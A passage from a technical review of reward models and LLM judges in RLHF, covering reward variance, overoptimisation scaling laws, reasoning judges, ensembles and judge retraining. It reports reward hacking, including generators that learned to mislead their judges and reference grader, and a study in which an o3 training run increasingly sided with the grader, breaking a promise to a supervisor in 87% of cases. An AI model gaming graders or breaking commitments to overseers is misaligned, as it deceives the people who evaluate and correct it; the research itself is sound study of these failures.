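|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the generator | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the generator | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues first rescaled each judge's scores to have a variance of 1 across all prompts and answers. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a judge's total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, which doesn't help a generator choose between two answers to the same prompt.

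The shrunken version of ArmoRM raised the generator's quality much more slowly than judges that misranked a third or more of the generator's answer pairs. During roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on a learned judge worked better than training on ArmoRM, although ArmoRM was also the final grader. With longer training, quality under the learned judges levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of overoptimisation. The accurate judges also moved the generator less from its starting point to reach a given level of quality.

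A benchmark of fixed pairs from UltraFeedback would rank the judge in the table's third row as the best of the learned ones, but it was the worst at judging what this generator wrote. Judges that did well on fixed pairs but badly on the generator's own outputs trained generators poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

Reward variance alone predicts improvement less reliably than the main experiment suggests. Across the six judges in that experiment, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in quality after half a pass through the prompts, compared with −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificially shrunken judge. In three variations with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance dropped to between 0.26 and 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy did better, with correlations of 0.94 in the main experiment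 and 0.89, 0.73 and 0.29 in the variations.

Experiments with four public judges and six generators show why a judge's accuracy and variance both matter. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every generator, and training with it always raised its own score the most. But it was the least accurate judge, and training with it never produced the best generator according to ArmoRM. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the four, did best with four of the six generators, though one of those leads was within the noise. RewardBench was therefore some help in choosing among these judges.

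A judge built on Google's Gemma was narrowly the best for Pythia-1B, so a judge from an unrelated model family can still improve a generator. The results of Malik and colleagues suggest that a judge from the Pythia family would have done better, but the experiment can't show whether this is true because none of its four judges came from that family.

### Rescaling scores within a group

Multiplying all of judge A's scores by 50 would give it about the same variance as judge B without changing its rankings. GRPO makes this kind of adjustment automatically, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group. Suppose a group of five replies has two curt ones, two rambling ones and one polite one:

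| | Each curt reply | Each rambling reply | Polite reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | −1.07 | +0.27 | +1.60 |
| Judge B | −0.37 | −0.63 | +1.99 |

Judge B's advantage on the polite reply shrinks from a factor of 63 to about 1.2, and training with judge A now also teaches the right order of the two poor replies. The argument that training is slow with accurate judges whose scores are close together therefore applies mainly to methods that don't divide by the spread of the scores. Razin and colleagues used one such method, RLOO, in their main experiment. It only subtracts the average score of the other answers to the prompt. They report no GRPO run with the shrunken version of ArmoRM. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, should cancel the shrinkage almost completely, because they had multiplied all scores for a given prompt by the same factor.

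Rescaling can't restore information that the scores lack. If a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, there is no difference to enlarge. Rescaling also makes trivial differences look important. A gap of 0.01 might mean that one reply is more polite, or only that it has an extra comma, and GRPO amplifies it either way. Razin and colleagues similarly object that multiplying all scores by a constant also multiplies the noise in the gradient. In their preliminary experiments, this scaling didn't change the pattern of results.

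They repeated part of the experiment with public judges using GRPO. For Pythia-1B, the judge with the lowest variance produced the largest improvement, 0.131 on ArmoRM's normalised scale, while the other three produced improvements between 0.067 and 0.101. For two Llama generators, the differences between judges were mostly within the noise. These runs provide no evidence that higher variance leads to better generators under GRPO. Accuracy didn't predict the results well either. Two judges that were equally accurate on Pythia-1B's answers produced the largest and the smallest improvement.

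### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the idea that a more accurate judge can train a worse generator. It reported that moderately accurate judges produced the best generators. The generators were three T5 models, small even for 2024, and the only task was writing long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate judges scored relevance (with accuracies from 49% to 69%), factuality (64% to 77%) and completeness (44% to 70%).

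Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate judges lead to overfitting. Reward variance is another possible explanation, but it fits only partly, because the most successful judges gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness but less varied scores for factuality.

The experiment is weak evidence for a general paradox. The final graders were themselves reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%, barely above the most accurate judges in the test, so they couldn't reliably measure small differences between generators. The search also compared noisy results from many combinations of judge and training length, so its best result is partly due to luck.

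More recent work on reasoning tasks supports accurate rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two generators on mathematics and logic with correct, random or deliberately wrong rewards. Correct rewards gave the best results or tied for them on every test, but their advantage depended on what the generator could already do. Qwen2.5-7B started at 40.8% on one mathematics test and reached 71.0% with correct rewards and 57.5% with random ones. On logic puzzles, it started at 1.5% and reached 42.6% with correct rewards but only 10.2% with random ones.

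Wu and colleagues argue that a model needs accurate rewards to learn an unfamiliar task, but that almost any reward can bring out an ability it already has. Their rewards came from checkable answers rather than preference judges. If the same holds for preferences, comparisons on tasks the generator already does fairly well will understate the value of an accurate judge.

### Judges trained on older generators

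Even a well-matched judge may become less useful as generators improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. The study compared older generators, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, with newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style. As on JudgeBench, the judge also had to pick the right answer in both presentation orders.

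They trained three models as judges, once on answers from older generators and once on answers from newer ones. The questions were the same in both cases. The table gives accuracy on new questions after a combination of supervised learning and DPO:

| Judge | Trained on | Older generators' answers | Newer generators' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Older | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | Newer | 57.6% | 59.3% |
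| Ministral-8B | Older | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | Newer | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | Older | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| | Newer | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on older answers scored three to six points lower on newer ones, which Singh and colleagues treat as a failure to adapt to stronger generators. The newer answers are also harder to judge. Before any training, the same three models scored about three to five points lower on them than on the older answers, which accounts for most or all of the drop for the two smaller judges.

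The benefit of retraining is better evidence that judges become outdated. On newer answers, judges trained on newer answers were 4.0, 7.6 and 5.9 points more accurate than those trained on older ones. On older answers, the effect of newer training data was smaller and less consistent. It lowered accuracy by 0.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.9 for Mistral-24B, but raised it by 2.1 for Ministral-8B. A developer who retrains a judge on newer answers therefore loses little accuracy on older models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, retraining raised accuracy on newer answers by 3.2 points for Ministral-8B and 4.4 for Mistral-24B, and both also improved slightly on older answers.

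Updating an old judge would take less training than starting again, but it worked less well. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on older answers and trained them for one more pass on newer ones. Accuracy on newer answers rose by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 for Mistral-24B and zero for Ministral-8B. Training on newer answers from the start raised it by 4.3 to 7.0 points, though the comparison gives this method an advantage because those judges had three passes through the newer answers rather than one.

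New questions caused a larger drop than new generators did. The Mistral-24B judge trained on newer answers was right 81.3% of the time on fresh answers to questions from its training set, but only 71.1% on questions it had not seen. The two smaller judges' accuracy fell by about six points.

The labels in these tests recorded whether an answer was correct, so judges trained on people's preferences may age differently. Singh and colleagues also didn't use the judges to train generators. Doing so with reinforcement learning would add another difficulty, because the judge's scores would determine how the generator changes during training.

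## What happens when a generator is optimised against a judge

Training against a judge can lead to overoptimisation, where the judge's score keeps rising while quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later experiments have reused their design.

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters, because collecting human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much. This reference judge picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised a generator, mostly a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, against the smaller judges using best-of-*n* sampling and PPO. They could track the scores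 from both the smaller judge and the reference judge throughout optimisation.

### The two curves

The training judge's score kept rising, but the reference score rose, peaked and then fell. It followed a simple function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

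Here $R$ is the gain in the reference judge's score, measured in standard deviations of that judge's scores. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training judge's errors lower it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

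For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 16 answers therefore gives a distance of about 1.35. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Suppose two judges both have an $\alpha$ of 1, while $\beta$ is 0.25 for the weaker judge and 0.20 for the better one. These values are invented, but they show what a better judge buys:

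| Answers per prompt | Distance $d$ | Gain, weaker judge | Gain, better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

Quality peaks at about 150 answers with the weaker judge and about 1,400 with the better one. The better judge improves quality by only 0.09 with 16 answers, but by 0.45 with 22,000. It gives a higher peak and allows more optimisation before quality falls, so a test with light optimisation will miss most of its benefit.

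The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues could fit the curves for judges of every size with the same $\alpha$, changing only $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gain from 1.36 to 1.79. Distances can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the generator much further for the same gain.

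DPO-type methods also overoptimise, even though they have no separate judge to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4 win rates.

### Why quality falls

Random errors alone would not produce a peak. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. An answer with score $s$ then has an expected quality of

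$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}\; s$$

If the noise in the judge's scores has a quarter of the variance of quality, each extra point on the judge's scale brings 0.8 points of quality. The scores overstate the gain, but more optimisation still improves quality.

Answer quality falls only if the judge's errors get worse as the generator's answers change. For example, longer answers may always be better in the judge's training data, so the judge keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to such failures on answers outside the range the judge learned from.

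Larger judges had smaller $\beta$ values and higher peaks. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Four times as much data improved the results substantially, but four passes through the same data were no better than one.

A larger generator did not exploit the judge sooner. The 6-billion-parameter generator started at a higher quality than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the training judge's score and the reference score was also nearly the same. This is evidence against the idea that stronger generators find a judge's mistakes faster, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

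### Training against judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) repeated the design with newer models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the reference judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning, which gave them a higher reward the closer their score was to the reference score.

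Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three generators with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges had not seen, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results on another 1,000 prompts. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and what then happened in training:

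| Judge | Agreement | Reference score of the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with written criteria from the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Overoptimised |
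| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average than with full effort |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Overoptimised |

Every generator trained with a non-reasoning judge overoptimised, and most reached the top score of 9 from their training judge. Larger non-reasoning judges raised peak performance and delayed the decline, but none prevented it. A judge's static agreement with the reference was again a poor predictor of how training would turn out, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge whose generators collapsed.

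Reasoning judges did not always prevent overoptimisation. It still occurred with judges that skipped the imitation stage and with those that wrote only about 43 tokens of reasoning instead of about 980. Quality also fell with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less than with its non-reasoning counterpart. Reasoning judges also needed a lot of compute. By default, Liu and colleagues used 32 chips to train the generator and another 32 to run the judge.

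With the successful judges, the reference score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But the generators earned these high scores by misleading the judges rather than answering well. Liu and colleagues found this by reading 100 outputs from one of the Llama generators, which consistently behaved this way.

### When the final grader is a model

Anyone who looked only at the reference score would have concluded that alignment had improved a lot. The reference judge scored no answers during the generators' training, but the judges that did had been trained to imitate its reasoning. They probably copied its weaknesses as well, so answers that fooled them also fooled the reference judge. Judges that skipped the imitation stage were never trained on that reasoning, and the generators that fooled them did not fool the reference judge.

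GPT-4.1, a grader from outside the experiment, also missed the problem. It gave the Llama generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%, though both are far more capable models. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the Llama generator scored only 39.1%, but a version trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses reached 86.2%. The two Qwen generators did not do as well on this benchmark, so the effect does not always carry over to a new grader.

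A rising reference score is therefore only weak evidence of quality, although a falling one is good evidence of overoptimisation. This caution applies to every result with a model as the final grader, including the large gains that *R-Align* reported on WildBench and Arena-Hard. Those gains may be real, but none of the generators in that comparison beat the starting model on AIME, where a program can check the answers. Claims of improvement are much stronger when they rest on human grading or checkable tasks, and reading even a small sample of outputs can reveal a failure that the scores don't show.

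### Generators that learn to favour the grader

Besides learning the flaws of one judge, a generator may learn a more general tendency to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developers want. Ordinary tests cannot detect this tendency while the grader rewards the intended behaviour, because a generator that follows its developers' intentions would act the same way.

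Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader favours a behaviour $f$ and the developers favour its opposite. A second copy learned from documents with the roles reversed. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the rates at which the first and second copies show $f$, the measure is

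$$P_1 - P_2$$

and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then either break the promise or fail to finish its work:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Difference |
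|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
| Late | 9% | 87% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late model broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Most of the difference therefore came from the model becoming honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of other authorities as training went on. Their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. In a separate comparison, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points, while the rise for Kimi K2.5 was only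 from 2 to 15.

These results cover coding tasks and an automatic code grader, so they may not hold for chat models trained with preference judges. Still, they suggest a limit on what a better judge can achieve. A more accurate judge leaves fewer errors to exploit, but when two generators both answer well, it gives them the same reward even if one has learned to help users and the other has only learned to get high scores.

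### Penalising distance

The KL penalty is the standard way to limit overoptimisation, but it did little in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting generator, the reference score was about the same with or without it. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the generator overoptimised every time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why one might expect this. The penalty limits how far the generator can move but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

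Regularisation can still make training less sensitive to tiny errors in the judge's scores. Suppose a judge scores two replies 0.80 and 0.79. Without regularisation, the optimal generator always writes the first. If the first score drops by 0.02, the optimal generator always writes the second, although the best achievable score has only fallen from 0.80 to 0.79. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that such jumps can occur when several answers are equally good or nearly so, and that a bonus for varied output (entropy regularisation) turns them into gradual changes.

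A KL penalty has the same effect here if the starting generator writes both replies equally often. With $\beta = 0.05$, the first reply's share falls only from 55% to 45%. But the generator then writes the lower-scoring reply almost half the time, even when the difference in quality is real.

### Combining several judges

Another remedy is to score each answer with several judges and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three judges give one answer 9, 5 and 3, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, but a cautious rule that ranks answers by their lowest score would choose the second. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this rule and another that penalises disagreement, in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. Both rules practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-*n* sampling, even with 25% of the labels wrong,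 and always reduced it in PPO.

Several judges help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared with the others. Averaging $m$ judges leaves a variance of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{m}$$

so five judges bring it down to 0.6, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for the trained generator: as judges with a shared bias are added, it converges on the one that best satisfies the biased average.

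Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of judges worked better than a single judge, and that groups worked best when their judges differed from pretraining onwards rather than only in fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking survived because every judge made similar mistakes. Judges trained on the same preference labels are likely to share any bias in those labels, such as a bias towards long answers.

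### Updating the judge during training

If judges fail because the generator's answers have changed, retraining them on the new answers should help. Gao and colleagues worked out how much under simple assumptions. Divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new judge for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, adding up the stages gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

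so retraining adds $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 2.7$, a single new judge halfway through raises the gain from 1.36 to about 2.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the formula must fail for very short stages.

Updating both models can also be unstable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind collapsed after some number of batches, and that a small change to the generator's update rule prevents this. The resulting method, which alternates between updating the judge and the generator, beat training on fixed data. Updating the generator without a judge gave a smaller improvement. A simulator supplied the preferences, so human labels might give different results.

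*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates the judge without new labels. R2M gives the judge the generator's internal activations as well as its answers. After each training step, it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt and uses the pair to update a small part of the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate was 29.5% with ordinary GRPO, 32.0% when only the judge's score head was updated, and 35.6% with R2M. For summaries of Reddit posts, updating only the score head lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 67.0%, while R2M raised it to 81.0%. These gains were measured at the end of fixed training runs, so they do not establish whether R2M prevents a later decline. The judge also learns from its own rankings, which could reinforce its existing mistakes.

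Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the judge alone and correct its scores. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for bad habits that the judge seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a second model checks every new answer against that list. The reward becomes

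$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that the answer triggers})$$

They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and story writing. Both benchmarks use language models as graders:

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Training judge's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, judge only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
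| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, judge only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties target this kind of repetition, and the largest gain in counselling was on a scale that measures natural, unformulaic language. The generator also scored higher on the other four scales, including clinical accuracy, so the benefit probably goes beyond style.

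Baldo and colleagues then used the bad habits they had found to build a better counselling judge. They expanded the original set of about 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 more, each contrasting a good answer with one that showed those habits, and started a new run. The new judge was 78.61% accurate on its test set, compared with 78.48% for the old one. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the generator exploited mostly different weaknesses. Adding penalties during this run improved the results again.

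## Whether judging is easier than generating

Training a judge makes most sense if recognising a good answer takes less skill than writing one, because a judge could then guide a generator more capable than itself. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives an example from programming. People miss many bugs when they read a large body of code, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

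### Verifier's law and its limits

Jason Wei (2025) collects tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, such as sudoku, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to check as to solve, and some are harder to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

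Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at once.
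- The result of the check closely tracks quality.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

A trained preference judge gives some of these properties to tasks that lack them. It can score a reply to the professor in seconds, and it can score and rank thousands of replies at once. But it can't make people agree on how apologetic the student should be, and its scores carry the noise and biases of its training labels. It also becomes less reliable as the generator's answers change, whereas the answer key to a sum stays correct whatever the generator writes.

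Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also observes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few of the hard-to-verify tasks that could have counted against the law.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that checking isn't easier than generating in general. The intuition that it is comes partly from NP, a class of problems in computer science that includes many that seem very hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. But a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so NP can't show that checking is easier for other problems. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine for every possible program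 whether it stops.

In practice, a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, and a student can reject a draft email whose tone is hard to judge. This works less well when the drafts come from a search for whatever the reader will accept, because a misleading draft gives the reader no reason to reject it. Training against a judge is such a search, and it produced the Llama generators whose misleading answers scored highly even with a reference judge that wasn't used in their training.

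Leike's example also involves an easier kind of checking than developers often need. Confirming that a particular line contains a bug is much easier than confirming that the whole program has none.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, to whether judging is easier than generating. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate almost any work and inspect the results. But checking can be easier than doing the work and still be too hard for people to do reliably. Choosing the better of two contracts takes less skill than drafting one, yet most people would choose badly. If judging is relatively easy, a developer can improve a judge with little effort, but the judge's absolute accuracy determines how far the developer can safely optimise a generator against it.

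### Why learning a judge first can help

Human labels can train a generator directly through DPO, or they can train a judge that then trains the generator. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why the longer route often works better. Let $T$ stand for people's true preferences, $D$ for the labels, $r$ for the judge and $\pi$ for a generator that learns about preferences only from that judge. If $I(T;D)$ measures how much the labels reveal about the preferences, then

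$$I(T;\pi) \le I(T;r) \le I(T;D)$$

Each step can lose information about what people want, and none can add any. Sampling new answers from the generator doesn't help, because the judge labels them. Swamy and colleagues also prove that both routes produce the same generator if the judge and the generator can represent exactly the same set of preferences and training finds the best version of each.

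Swamy and colleagues got a different result when they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human labels and algorithm for both routes. On the longer route, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each post, the judge ranked them, and DPO trained the generator on the best and worst. GPT-4o graded the final summaries, and the longer route's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the labels or only a fraction. The judge also improved a generator already trained on the same labels with DPO.

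Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results, which suggests that the extra samples didn't help simply by making the optimisation easier. The judge still improved the DPO-trained generator when all the labelled summaries came from a single model, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on judges benefiting more than generators from varied training data.

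Their preferred explanation is that judging follows a simpler rule than writing, which they illustrate with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few labelled routes may be enough to teach that. But producing a route requires knowing the right direction at every junction, which takes many more examples to learn. Once the judge has learned its rule, the generator can find the directions by trial and error. In effect, training a judge first and then a generator uses extra computation to make up for missing labels.

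If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, the judge improved the DPO-trained generator's win rate by about one point at most. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a formula that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the generated one. A judge needs the reference summaries to apply this formula perfectly, and a generator that had them could simply copy them. The judge didn't improve the generator's score in this case, but another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the generator hadn't reached its limit.

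These tests support the explanation but don't prove it. Swamy and colleagues never measured how complicated the judges and generators were, and GPT-4o graded most of the results. The advantage was also absent in the RewardBench 2 experiments, where DPO without a separate judge did as well as PPO with a well-matched one. And the finding concerns how to use a fixed set of labels, so it doesn't show that a larger judge is a better use of resources than a larger generator.

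### Good writers are usually good judges

If judging were a separate skill, the best judges might be quite different models from the best writers. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) tested this in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* with 15 models, most of them open. GPT-4o was the "preference oracle", the model whose choices count as correct. They ranked the models as generators by having GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, and as judges by measuring how closely each model's choices between two answers matched GPT-4o's.

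They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated:

| Prompts | All pairs of answers | Pairs on which GPT-4o was consistent |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.743 | 0.839 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.793 | 0.971 |

On WildBench, the correlation was 0.938 for consistent pairs, meaning those where GPT-4o gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places. This filter removed more than half of the comparisons, so the high correlations describe only those that were fairly clear-cut for GPT-4o.

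The correlations also depend on the choice of oracle. With Llama-3-70B as the oracle, the correlation on Arena-Hard was about 0.9. It was much lower with small models such as Llama-3-8B, presumably because their judgments are less reliable. Shared preferences may also raise the correlations, since a model whose preferences match GPT-4o's will tend to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and to choose the same answers as GPT-4o, whether or not people would agree.

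Chatbot Arena's human votes provide a separate check. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called AlignEval, which tests models only as judges, on 2,671 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then compared several rankings of 23 models with the Chatbot Arena ranking, which they used in a version that adjusts for style:

| Basis of the ranking | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
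|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels from HelpSteer3 | 0.813 |
| Agreement with GPT-4o (AlignEval) | 0.856 |
| Agreement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (AlignEval) | 0.885 |
| Written answers on Arena-Hard, graded by GPT-4o | 0.911 |
| IFEval | 0.919 |
| IFEval combined with either version of AlignEval | 0.946 |

IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows precise instructions, predicted the human ranking better than any of the judging tests. Adding AlignEval to it improved the prediction a little. Human labels did worst, which Liu and colleagues attribute to less carefully chosen prompts.

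The 23 models also ranged from 2 billion to at least 405 billion parameters, and a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to get. Among models closer in ability, the AlignEval order often differed from Chatbot Arena's. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 38th on Chatbot Arena and Mistral Small was 71st, yet Mistral Small scored higher on both versions of AlignEval. The rankings also depended on which model supplied the labels. An earlier GPT-4o came second with GPT-4o's labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with Claude's.

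It is therefore sensible for a developer choosing a judge from existing models to try a strong generator first. A better base model is likely to help in both roles, so the choice between improving the judge and improving the generator is mostly about where to put effort in later specialised training. That training can improve one skill without the other. Liu and colleagues warn that training a model to judge could raise its AlignEval score without improving its own answers.

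Their result also doesn't show that judging is easier than generating. The correlation compares models with one another, so it could be high even if every model judged much worse than it wrote.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both generators and judges on more than 4,400 questions about mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 64 times. Each judge then read samples of these answers, reasoned in writing and marked each one correct or incorrect, without seeing the known solution.

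Zhou and colleagues measured how often judges accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. Judges accepted more of the right answers when the questions were easier. Judging partly involved generating, because judges often solved the question themselves and compared results, so their own mistakes led them to reject right answers. On hard questions, the judge's own solution contained an error in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a right answer.

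The share of wrong answers a judge rejected depended heavily on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradict themselves, whereas strong ones can carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend with models trained to reason at length and with a much larger Qwen model.

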